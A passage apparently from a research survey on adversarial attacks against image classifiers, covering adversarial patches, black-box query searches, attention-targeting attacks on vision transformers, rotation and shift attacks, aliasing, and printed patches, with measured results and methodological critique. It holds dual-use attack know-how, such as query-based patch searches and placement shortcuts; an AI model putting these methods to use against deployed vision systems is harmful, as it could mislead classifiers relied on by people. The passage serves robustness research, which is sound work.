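The loss in these experiments differs slightly from Brown and colleagues'. Each step raises the logit of the target class and lowers the logit of the class that currently has the highest one. The loss uses logits because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' logits, and the search converges faster without it. The search stops when the target's probability reaches 90% or after 10,000 steps.

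Karmon and colleagues began with patches made for one image and one position near a corner, and let the pixel values go beyond the range an image file can hold. The network gave the target label in 91% of trials, with at least 90% confidence in 79%, and it gave some wrong label in 98%. (The paper gives the number of trials as 100 in one place and 110 in another.) When they moved a patch by a single pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence.

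They then made universal patches for 14 target classes, sampling a new image and position at every step. Patches limited to ordinary pixel values and pasted in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs produced the target label 74.1% of the time, but reached 90% confidence only 28.3% of the time. Without the limit on pixel values, the patches produced the target label 89% of the time.

A 2% patch therefore did nearly as well here as a 10% patch did for Brown and colleagues. Karmon and colleagues attribute the difference in size to their relaxed requirements, since their patch attacked a single known network and didn't have to survive rotation or changes of scale.

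Results also varied widely between classes, which their averages don't show. The "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability above 0.9 on most kinds of photograph, while the "volcano" patch usually stayed below 0.2. Almost every patch worked poorly on photographs of hatchets and academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small square can hold the stitching of a baseball more easily than the overall shape of a mountain. Comparisons between papers on targeted patches therefore need to account for which targets each paper used.

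### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only query the model has to find a patch by trial and error. Yang and colleagues shorten the search by preparing textures beforehand. They used VGG19, a network they did not attack, to build a library of 30 textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A small program then learns by reinforcement learning where to put a patch and which piece of which texture to fill it with. Its reward increases with the probability that the target network assigns to the label the attacker wants. If one patch isn't enough, the attack adds another.

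This attack cut ResNet50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3% with up to eight patches, each covering 2% of the image. Together the patches covered 3.1% of the image on average, and the attack used about 980 queries. When the attack aimed for a specific wrong label, with up to ten patches of 4% each, it succeeded on 99.7% of images, with an average coverage of 10% and about 8,600 queries.

Those rates are not comparable with results for a single patch. *Sparse-RS* reports a retest of Yang and colleagues' attack with only one patch allowed, next to a simpler method based on random search. That method starts with a patch of randomly coloured squares. Each query tries either a new colour for a small area of the patch or a new position for the whole patch, and the program keeps the change only if the loss falls. The attempted changes get smaller as the search goes on. The success rates on 500 ImageNet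 images were:

| Goal and patch size | Network | Yang and colleagues, one patch | *Sparse-RS* | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 20 by 20 pixels (0.8%) | VGG | 46.1% | 87.8% | 98.3% |
| Any wrong label, 20 by 20 pixels (0.8%) | ResNet | 49.0% | 79.5% | 82.2% |
| Chosen label, 40 by 40 pixels (3.2%) | VGG | 5.1% | 72.7% | 99.4% |
| Chosen label, 40 by 40 pixels (3.2%) | ResNet | 6.0% | 55.6% | 94.8% |

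The black-box attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image to produce any wrong label and up to 50,000 to produce a chosen one. The random search needed a median of only about 430 queries to produce any wrong label, and on ResNet it came within 3 points of the white-box attack. Knowing the model's weights was still a large advantage for producing a chosen label.

The same search can also build a universal patch by testing each change on 30 images at once, at random positions. Given 100,000 queries, patches of 50 by 50 pixels (5% of the image) made VGG output the target label 71% to 73% of the time. Patches built by a white-box attack on ResNet and transferred to VGG did so 3.3% of the time. An attacker who can send many queries therefore does much better than one who has to rely on a single substitute network.

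### Reusing patches on other networks

Pintor and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale. They built ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each for a different target class, and published them so others could test a network without running an attack. They trained the patches on three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels. They then pasted each patch into 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

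On the three training networks, the patches produced the target label for 26%, 43% and 61% of the images. On three standard networks not used in training, they did so for only 2% to 11%. Accuracy still fell from 69.7% to 46.9% on GoogLeNet and from 69.6% to 41.2% on Inception v3. The target label was among GoogLeNet's five highest-scoring classes for about a third of the images, so some of the patches' intended effect transferred even where the attack failed.

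Networks trained on much more data lost less accuracy, and the best of them fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%. Pintor and colleagues describe their test as a quick approximation, because an attack computed on the network itself would reduce accuracy more. A good score on these ten patches shows only that patches built on three old networks don't transfer well to the new one.

### Where the patch goes

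In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (August 2025), Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi used the same ten patches to measure how much position matters. They pasted the patches, without rotation, at every second pixel of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. They also tried the patches shrunk to 25 by 25 and 10 by 10 pixels.

The patch's position strongly affected whether it caused an error. At a random position, the full-size "plate" patch caused an error on 39% of the images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, but 84% of those images had at least one position where it caused an error. For the "electric guitar" patch, the figures were 32% and 94%. Even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels caused an error in at least one position on about 70% of images. A patch of that size covers 0.2% of the image, although the figure given in the paper is 2%.

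Finding the best position would take an attacker thousands of queries to the model for each image, so Kimhi and colleagues also tested a shortcut that needs none. A segmentation network labels each pixel as object or background, and the patch goes on the area most likely to belong to an object. On ResNet-50 this raised the "plate" patch's success rate from 39% to 46%. The paper's summary mentions gains of 8 to 13 points, but its table shows gains over random placement of only 2 to 7 points across the networks and patches tested. The shortcut gives a small part of the advantage of an exhaustive search.

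### Salience

Brown and colleagues attribute their attack's success to how researchers label ImageNet. Each photograph has only one correct label, so a network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. They argue that an optimised patch is far more salient to the network than any real object. A real toaster performed weakly as a control, which fits this explanation, since the patch evidently contained something a toaster doesn't.

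Karmon and colleagues tested the idea by trying to repair patched images. They used gradient steps to change any pixel until the network returned to the correct label, then looked at where the changes were concentrated. If the network's output depended mainly on the patch, the repair should have altered mainly the patch. For universal patches with ordinary pixel values, the 42-by-42 area with the largest total change overlapped the patch in only about 5% of cases, and the area containing the largest single change overlapped it in less than 1%. An area chosen at random would have overlapped it in about 2.7%.

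This counts against a simple version of the salience explanation but doesn't refute it. All the patches were in the bottom right corner, while the objects were mostly near the middle, where a repair has the most object features to use. More importantly, the easiest way to correct an error isn't necessarily to remove its cause. If a patch has pushed the score for "iPod" very high, strengthening the features of the pictured car may take smaller changes than removing the patch's effect.

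A related idea is that patches exploit the tendency of ImageNet networks to recognise objects by texture. Yang and colleagues tried their textured patches on a network trained on photographs with scrambled textures so that it would rely on shape. It did no better than an ordinary network, and its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.5% when patches covered about 5% of the image. Either patches don't depend on a preference for texture, or the training left enough of that preference for them to exploit.

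### Receptive fields in convolutional networks

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels for a unit in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second, and 7 by 7 in the third. Most networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes the fields grow much faster. In a network such as ResNet50, the last units have fields large enough to cover the whole image.

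A large receptive field lets a small patch affect more positions in a network's final feature grid. ResNet50 ends with a 7-by-7 grid and averages each feature over all 49 positions. To raise that average by one unit, a patch that could affect only one position would have to raise the feature there by 49 units, while a patch that can affect all 49 would need to raise it by only one unit at each.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found some support for this explanation. Patches fooled ResNet18 more often near the centre of the image than near the edges. To check whether this was because photographers put objects in the centre, they repeated the test on photographs whose main object was in a corner. The centre was still the most vulnerable place. They suggest that central pixels affect more of the network's units than corner pixels do. This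 remains a conjecture, because they did not vary the size of the receptive fields while holding everything else fixed.

### Attention in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, attention lets any tile influence any other from the first layer on. The network computes three lists of numbers for each tile: a query, a key and a value. To update a tile, it multiplies that tile's query with every tile's key to get one similarity score per tile. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the updated tile is the weighted average of all the values.

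Softmax makes this useful to an attacker. If an image has 196 tiles with equal scores, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch raises the score of its own tile by 8, that tile's weight rises to about 94%, leaving about 6% for the rest of the image. A patch that does this for most queries dominates the whole computation.

Early studies had found transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks, and some credited their global view of the image. *Patch-Fool* (2022) challenged this finding with an attack that altered a single tile of the image to target the transformer's attention mechanism. Gu and colleagues found that some training techniques alone could change how easily a patch fooled a network, so they trained ResNet50 and DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size and accuracy, in exactly the same way. A white-box patch covering one 16-by-16-pixel tile, 0.5% of the image, made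 DeiT-small misclassify 61.5% of images and ResNet50 30.6%. With two such patches, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%.

DeiT-small withstood accidental damage better than ResNet50, the reverse of the result for adversarial patches. When Gu and colleagues applied noise, blur and similar corruptions to 96 of the 196 tiles, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet50 18.2%. Maps of the transformer's attention showed that it gave little weight to corrupted tiles but a lot to adversarial ones. Attention thus helps a transformer disregard accidental damage but can also make it concentrate on an adversarial patch.

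Several further results point to attention as the cause. Mixer also divides the image into tiles and lets them all interact, but it does not use attention. Its error rate was 31.4%, about the same as ResNet50's, so a global view alone does not explain the weakness. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small neighbourhoods, were about as robust as convolutional networks. When Gu and colleagues flattened the softmax in DeiT so that no tile could easily dominate, patches succeeded less often.

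Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why ordinary attacks had understated the problem. The gradient can reach a patch through the values or through the attention weights. In trained transformers the part that runs through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller, because softmax barely responds to small changes when one score is already far ahead. A standard attack therefore works almost entirely on the values. Lovisotto and colleagues added a second term to the loss that directly rewards a high similarity score for the patch's tile, before softmax. They put a 16-by-16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured robust accuracy:

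| Network | Share of image | No patch | Standard attack | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The standard attack here is PGD with momentum, in which each step follows a running average of past gradients. Without momentum, the attack left DeiT-B at 36.0% accuracy, so adding momentum lowered that network's accuracy more than adding the attention term did. Lovisotto and colleagues also warn that placing the patch in a corner may make ResNet50 look more robust than it is, because a patch in the centre could harm a convolutional network more. Gu and colleagues' map of vulnerable positions supports this warning, but their transformers also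 did worse than their ResNets with randomly placed patches.

The transformers in these experiments are several years old. CLIP is an important family of newer classifiers. Its models learn to match images with captions and can then classify a photograph by choosing the best-fitting phrase from any list. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal patch for infrared images that works on OpenAI's CLIP and on EVA-CLIP, a separately trained model. CLIP labelled some images "person" with more than 96% confidence, but gave them labels such as "zebra" and "giraffe" once the patch was added. These illustrative examples show that such errors are possible, but not how often they occur.

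### What a pasted patch leaves out

A digital test gives the attacker perfect control of the pixels, and some of the strongest results depend on it. Gu and colleagues aligned their patches exactly with the transformer's tiles. When they computed patches for random positions that straddled several tiles, the error rate of DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. A finished patch almost never worked after they moved it by one pixel, and it worked about 8% of the time after a shift of exactly one tile, or 16 pixels. No one holding a sticker in front of a camera could place it that precisely, so these results show a weakness in the network more than a danger from printed patches.

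Patches built with expectation over transformation are more robust, but only to the changes their makers simulated. Rotating and resizing a patch in software doesn't reproduce glare, an out-of-focus lens or a printer's limited colours.

A failed digital attack also does not show that a network is safe. With a 16-by-16 patch, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 49.8% under the random search from *Sparse-RS*, but to 0.1% under the attack that targets attention.

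### Why a control patch matters

A patch can cause an error simply by hiding the right part of the image, without any clever pattern. Using up to three plain grey rectangles, with positions and shapes found by search, Yang and colleagues reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 72.8% to zero while covering 6.6% of the image on average. Plain patches did badly only when the attacker wanted a particular label, because they remove information and add almost none. Even with optimised colours, they succeeded on only 26% of images while covering 18% of the area.

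An experiment that counts any wrong label as a success needs a control patch of the same size in the same place, filled with grey or random noise. Pintor and colleagues included random patches in a comparison of 127 networks, and found that a network's ordinary accuracy predicted its accuracy under random patches better than its accuracy under optimised ones. Kimhi and colleagues' tables compare only positions of optimised patches, so it is hard to tell how much of the 70% success rate at 10 by 10 pixels comes from the pattern and how much from having thousands of chances to cover a decisive detail.

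An experiment on adversarial patches can mislead if it doesn't include an unoptimised image as a control. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, October 2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on ten simulated tasks. The model completed 54.4% of runs without a patch. Success fell to 46.8% when an optimised patch appeared for three short intervals during each run, and to 26.0% with ten intervals. An unoptimised picture of a robot gripper reduced success even more, to 30.4% with three intervals and 4.4% with ten.

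A reader who saw only the first pair of numbers would attribute the whole drop to the optimisation. But the picture of a gripper is not a neutral control, because the model may have mistaken it for the robot's own hand. The optimised patch was also designed to distort one component of the predicted movements, not to make the task fail. Horiba and colleagues made white, black and random-noise patches but used them only to test a patch detector. Running the robot's tasks with those patches in view would show how much of the drop comes from blocking the camera.

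## Digital experiments with rotation, translation and scaling

Rotating, shifting or scaling an image takes only a few parameters, so researchers can search the possibilities far more thoroughly than they can for patches. Some have looked for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label. Others have set limits on the transformation and counted how many images the classifier still labels correctly at the worst setting allowed.

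### The smallest transformation that fools a classifier

*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures transformations by how much they change the image, so that a 10-degree rotation can be compared with a four-pixel shift. The ordinary ℓ2 distance works badly for this because it can stop growing as the transformation gets larger. For example, once a white bar on a black background no longer overlaps its original position, moving or rotating it further doesn't increase the distance. Fawzi and Frossard therefore transform the image gradually and add up the small ℓ2 distances between successive versions. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such route.

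Their score for an image I and a classifier f is

Δ(I) = min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖, over all transformations τ for which f(I_τ) ≠ f(I)

where I_τ is the transformed image, e is the transformation that changes nothing, and d is the geodesic distance. Dividing by the image's own ℓ2 norm makes bright and dark images comparable. A higher score means that the classifier withstands larger transformations.

The Manitest algorithm searches a grid of transformations with steps of half a pixel in translation, 9 degrees in rotation and 0.1 in scale. Starting from the unchanged image, it tries transformations in order of distance and stops at the first one that changes the label. It needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients. The distances it computes are approximate, but Fawzi and Frossard found them accurate enough on a fine grid.

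On MNIST, a small convolutional network scored 1.5 against combinations of shifts, rotations and scaling, while a linear support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier, scored 0.6. Accuracy did not predict these scores well. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network reduced its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased its score. Even so, the transformation that fooled the three-layer network was hardly perceptible on images with average or below-average scores.

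Manitest's running time grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large networks. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, developed a faster method, ManiFool, that follows the gradient:

1. Choose a rival class, and compute the gradient of g, the gap between the current label's score and the rival's, with respect to the pixels.
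2. Find the small transformation whose effect on the pixels comes closest to the direction that closes the gap.
3. Apply it to the image and check the label.
4. Repeat until the label changes. Do the same for other likely classes and keep the smallest transformation found.

Step 2 is a least-squares problem. Let J be a matrix with one column for each transformation parameter, listing how fast each pixel changes as that parameter increases. The direction to move in is then

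u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇g

A pixel attack would change the image along −∇g. This formula keeps only the part of that direction that rotation, translation or scaling can produce.

Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest on 1,000 MNIST images. When shifts, rotations and scaling were all allowed, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5. ManiFool's transformations were 1% to 9% larger on average than Manitest's, depending on which kinds were allowed. One further round of training on CIFAR-10 images transformed by ManiFool raised a ResNet-18's score against affine transformations from 1.13 to 1.78, while training on random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55.

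On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, deeper networks withstood larger transformations than shallower ones of the same family. This did not always hold across families, since ResNet-18 was easier to fool than the shallower VGG-16. When the transformations were random, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks, which they had not done consistently under worst-case transformations.

### Up to 30 degrees and a tenth of the width

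Engstrom and colleagues set their limits in degrees and pixels, which are easier to interpret than a geodesic score. A reader can't tell from a score of 1.13, for example, how far a camera can tilt before a classifier fails. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or 24 pixels on ImageNet.

A rotation moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from the centre. With the centre at (0, 0), a 10-degree turn takes a pixel at (100, 0) to (98.5, 17.4), a distance of 17.4 pixels, but moves a pixel at (10, 0) by 1.7 pixels.

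Engstrom and colleagues searched the allowed transformations in three ways:

- The gradient attack starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, each 1% of the allowed range.
- The worst-of-10 attack draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- The grid search tries 31 angles and five values for each shift, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations.

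The gradient attack is possible because bilinear interpolation makes pixel values change smoothly as the picture moves. A new pixel sampled 60% of the way from a pixel of value 0.2 to a neighbour of value 0.7 gets 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50. If the sampling point moves a tenth of a pixel further, the value rises to 0.55. The program can therefore calculate how each pixel changes with the angle and the shifts, and combine this with the ordinary pixel gradient.

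The standard networks, trained without any special defence, had these accuracies:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
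| Grid search, both together | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Even the grid search figures may overstate the classifiers' robustness. The grid's angles are 2 degrees apart and its ImageNet shifts are 12 pixels apart, so it can miss errors that occur only between those points.

Rotations caused more errors than shifts. The two restricted searches tried similar numbers of transformations, 31 rotations and 25 shifts, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. Combining rotations and shifts was much more effective than using either alone. On MNIST, the classifier labeled most images correctly under every rotation and most under every shift, but only about a quarter under every combination.

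Errors across the ten random attempts are concentrated on certain images. If every ImageNet photograph had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly after each random transformation, only about 1% would be classified correctly after all ten. The measured figure was 47.8%. On the full grid, Engstrom and colleagues found that most images were misclassified under only a few transformations, but a substantial minority were misclassified under a fifth or more of the combinations.

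An attacker with no knowledge of the model could therefore do well by submitting ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each image. This was more effective on all three datasets than the gradient attack, which requires the model's weights. The row for a single random transformation is closer to the situation of an attacker who gets only one attempt and doesn't test it first. That attacker would have reduced ImageNet accuracy by about 13 points.

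### Why gradient search fails here

The gradient attack's weakness is surprising because when Mądry and colleagues used PGD to make small pixel changes, it reached similar losses wherever it started. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and sideways shift for several images from each dataset, they found many separate peaks, most of them too low to cause an error. A gradient attack climbs to a nearby peak and stops, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow.

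They also mapped the angles that fooled ImageNet classifiers on 50 photographs. The angles that caused errors were scattered among angles that didn't. A classifier might, for example, mislabel a photograph at 6 degrees, label it correctly at 10 and mislabel it again at 14. Testing only the most extreme angles would miss many of these errors.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that an uneven loss surface is a greater obstacle because there are so few parameters. An attacker who can change 150,528 pixel values separately can usually find a direction in which the loss still rises, but one who can change only an angle and two shifts has far fewer ways to get past a low local maximum.

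Results from attacks with more freedom support this. In *Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) let each pixel move separately by up to a set distance, about 0.3 pixels for CIFAR-10. Gradient steps worked well, and even one step considerably reduced the accuracy of a network trained to resist small pixel changes. Sun and colleagues combined separate pixel movements with an affine transformation and found that the loss became much smoother than for rotations and shifts alone. Their plots of the loss show its general shape but don't measure how often a gradient search would find the worst case.

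Engstrom and colleagues' results don't rule out a better gradient attack on rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps left accuracy slightly higher than one random transformation did. If the steps had reliably increased the loss, they should have improved on their random starting point, so the attack may have been overshooting. ManiFool, which adjusts its step size as it goes, came within 9% of Manitest's result on MNIST. But the loss has fewer local maxima on MNIST than on photographs, and Kanbak and colleagues made no such comparison on ImageNet. For this reason, Engstrom and colleagues question how close ManiFool gets to the true minimum.

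### Cropping and black corners

Rotating or shifting a picture pushes parts of it out of the frame, so a classifier might fail because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so cropping can't be the main cause of the errors.

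In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Engstrom and colleagues filled the areas left empty by rotation and translation with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. Grid search reduced the standard network's accuracy to 5.4% with mirrored edges and 8.1% with black ones, so the black areas don't explain the errors.

Training on random crops evidently makes a network somewhat more robust, though not enough to withstand a grid search. The standard ImageNet training procedure crops each photograph at random, which also varies the object's position. When Engstrom and colleagues left out this step, accuracy under grid search fell to 16.5%, about half the standard network's 31.4%.

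### Scaling and shear

Scaling helps an attacker about as much as rotation does, at least on handwritten digits. In Kanbak and colleagues' comparison, the average Manitest score was 1.54 when the attacker could only shift the digit, 1.33 with shifting and rotation, 1.32 with shifting and scaling, and 1.25 with all three.

Very small changes of scale can also change a label. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shrank ImageNet photographs to 100 pixels on the shorter side and placed them on a black 224-by-224-pixel canvas. Enlarging or shifting the picture by a single pixel changed some networks' labels about 30% of the time, though no one could see the difference. Azulay and Weiss applied the same change to every image and did not search for a harmful one.

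The effect of shear is harder to assess separately because Kanbak and colleagues' affine attack on ImageNet networks can also rotate, shift and stretch the image. Their results show that small affine transformations can fool the networks. Some transformed images look almost unchanged but receive a different label, such as a horse that AlexNet labels as a basset hound.

### Aliasing

A one-pixel shift can affect a convolutional network's output, which seems strange because the network applies the same filters everywhere. Moving the image should therefore only move each filter's responses. Many networks then average each feature over all positions, which should remove information about where the object was.

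This reasoning overlooks subsampling. To save computation, most networks keep only some of the positions as the image passes through their layers, often every second one. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with one row of values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling, a common operation, keeps the larger value from each pair, so it reduces the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one place to the left and the first value wraps around to the end, the pairs become (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and max-pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average response doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the pattern is the same.

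In signal processing, this problem is called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, avoiding it requires at least two samples for each cycle of the finest detail in a signal. If a row of responses contains detail too fine for the sampling rate, the sampled values depend on exactly where the samples fall. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling of InceptionResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, at a factor of 60 in each direction. An exactly matching result then requires a shift that is a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of only one shift in 3,600. When they trained classifiers on the outputs of successive layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of labels in the early layers but more in the deeper ones.

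The usual remedy is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang first takes the larger value of each overlapping pair, then blurs the results and keeps every second value. The original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The individual values still differ, but both rows now average 0.75.

The improvement on ImageNet was small. Zhang found that blurring made ResNet50 up to 2.1 percentage points more likely to give the same label to two shifted versions of a photograph. It also raised ordinary accuracy by up to 0.9 points, which was unexpected because blurring discards detail. On short image sequences with gradual changes such as noise, rotation, scaling and tilt, blurring reduced how often the label changed between frames from 7.9% to 6.9%. These rates average over all the types of change, so the benefit for rotation alone may be larger or smaller.

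### What aliasing leaves unexplained

Blurring doesn't remove aliasing completely, because later operations in the network can put fine detail back. Azulay and Weiss blur a row containing a single spike and keep every second value, which gives 0, 4, 4, 0. If the spike starts one place further left, they get 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, as they should, but if the next layer passes on only values above 5, the first row gives nothing and the second gives 6. In their tests, networks with Zhang's blurring still changed their label in about 15% of cases when a small picture on a black canvas moved by one pixel.

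*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) changed the non-linear operations as well as the subsampling to eliminate aliasing throughout the network. A simpler solution is not to subsample at all. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10. Shifting the image did not change its output, and its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a comparable network with subsampling. They thought this approach required too much computation for large images.

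The training data also matter. ImageNet photographs tend to show the object in the middle of the frame and at a certain size. Azulay and Weiss found that networks had learned to ignore shifts mainly in photographs of this kind. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of a test image that closely resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, but it changed the label of the least typical images nearly 30% of the time. This also explains why the small pictures on a black canvas caused so much trouble, since the networks had seen few objects of that size. An attacker could exploit this by choosing unusually composed photographs.

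Aliasing is a good explanation for errors caused by moving an image one pixel, but it can account for only part of Engstrom and colleagues' results, in which rotations did more damage than shifts. A filter that responds to upright edges responds more weakly when those edges slant, so even a network with no aliasing and perfect tolerance of shifts would have little protection against a 30-degree rotation.

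### How people cope with rotated objects

In these experiments, a changed label counts as an error on the assumption that a person would still recognise the object. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and networks on the same images. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object against a plain background, both upright and in unusual orientations. The people and networks chose between two names for each object, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

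With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects, about the same as for upright ones. The best of five pure vision networks scored 70.1%, although all five had been almost perfect on upright objects. Part of this gap comes from how Ollikka and colleagues chose the images, since another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified nearly half of the rotated views. On the views that EfficientNet had recognised, people were still nearly perfect and the best vision network scored 82%.

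People recognised rotated objects much less accurately when they had little time. Twelve participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that stopped them from studying the afterimage. Their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks, while their accuracy on upright objects fell much less. Without a time limit, people took two seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising an unusual pose takes additional mental processing. They also found that hurried people made different mistakes from the networks.

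The rotations in this study were harder than those in an affine attack, because turning a 3D object can hide its familiar side and reveal its base, whereas rotating a photograph leaves everything visible. People who can recognise a chair from below should have little trouble with a photograph tilted by 30 degrees. It therefore seems safe to assume that rotation doesn't change the true label of most photographs, provided the person checking has a second or two to look.

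### Large pretrained models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments were trained on about a million images. Newer networks are trained on far larger collections, which contain objects in many more positions and sizes. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether these larger collections had solved the problem for shifts. They resized photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224-by-224 window, and moved the window by a few pixels while keeping the object fully in view. This imitates a slight turn of the camera, which removes part of the scene on one side and adds more on the other.

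Among the networks were DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. Shifman and Weiss also tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, in a small and a large version. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which some allowed shift changed the network's label:

| Network | Accuracy without a shift | Shifts of up to 1 pixel | Shifts of up to 9 pixels |
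|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 10.2% | 24.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| Michaeli and colleagues' alias-free network | 74.9% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

DINOv2 changed its label about half as often as ResNet50, but a shift of nine pixels or less still changed its label for about one photograph in six. OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet50 despite its very large training set, although this comparison is rough because Shifman and Weiss measured OpenCLIP's accuracy with a different classification method. The results for the large ConvNeXt and DINOv2 are too close to rank the two models on 1,000 images.

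The alias-free network's output changed least often, but it still changed in some cases. Its design guarantees the same output when an image is shifted so that pixels leaving one side return on the other. Camera movement brings new pixels into the frame, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Shifman and Weiss also report a much higher figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the output of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP for about 40% of images. Output here means the list of numbers a network computes before choosing a label. They used these numbers to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether a shift changed the match. Two pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar to a third, so a tiny change can reverse their order without changing the label. The 40% figure matters for image search and other systems built on these networks, but it isn't a classification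 error rate.

A larger comparison suggests that model size helps more than the amount of training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. At the rate for data, going from the smallest training set to the largest would reduce attack success only from about 36% to 23%. Data quality mattered too, since DINOv2 models were more robust than others trained on far more images. The attacks were coloured masks, pasted objects, noise and changes of artistic style, so the results are only indirect evidence about rotation. The two ConvNeXt networks show a similar benefit from size when images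 are shifted.

Scale had therefore narrowed the gap for shifts but not closed it. The best result for rotation comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. It identified 97.7% of the rotated objects in Ollikka and colleagues' test, almost as many as people did. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude from the same period did significantly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, as did SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. This suggests that large-scale training alone did not produce Gemini's result, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause. All these models have since been replaced by newer ones.

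Gemini's score also doesn't show that it could withstand an attacker. Gemini had only two names to choose from, and Ollikka and colleagues picked the difficult poses by testing them on EfficientNet. An attacker with access to Gemini could try many poses of the same object and keep one that fooled Gemini.

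## Printed and photographed attacks

When an attacker prints a patch, the printer, the lighting and the camera all alter its pattern before it reaches the classifier. The camera's position also introduces rotation, scaling and shear. These transformations can be attacks in themselves, but a printed patch has to work in spite of them.

### What printing and photographing change

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network on every attempt in a digital test by changing the pixels of a face by an average of only 1.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. When they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9, which would obscure such small changes. Printed attacks therefore usually rely on strong colours in a limited area, as a patch does.

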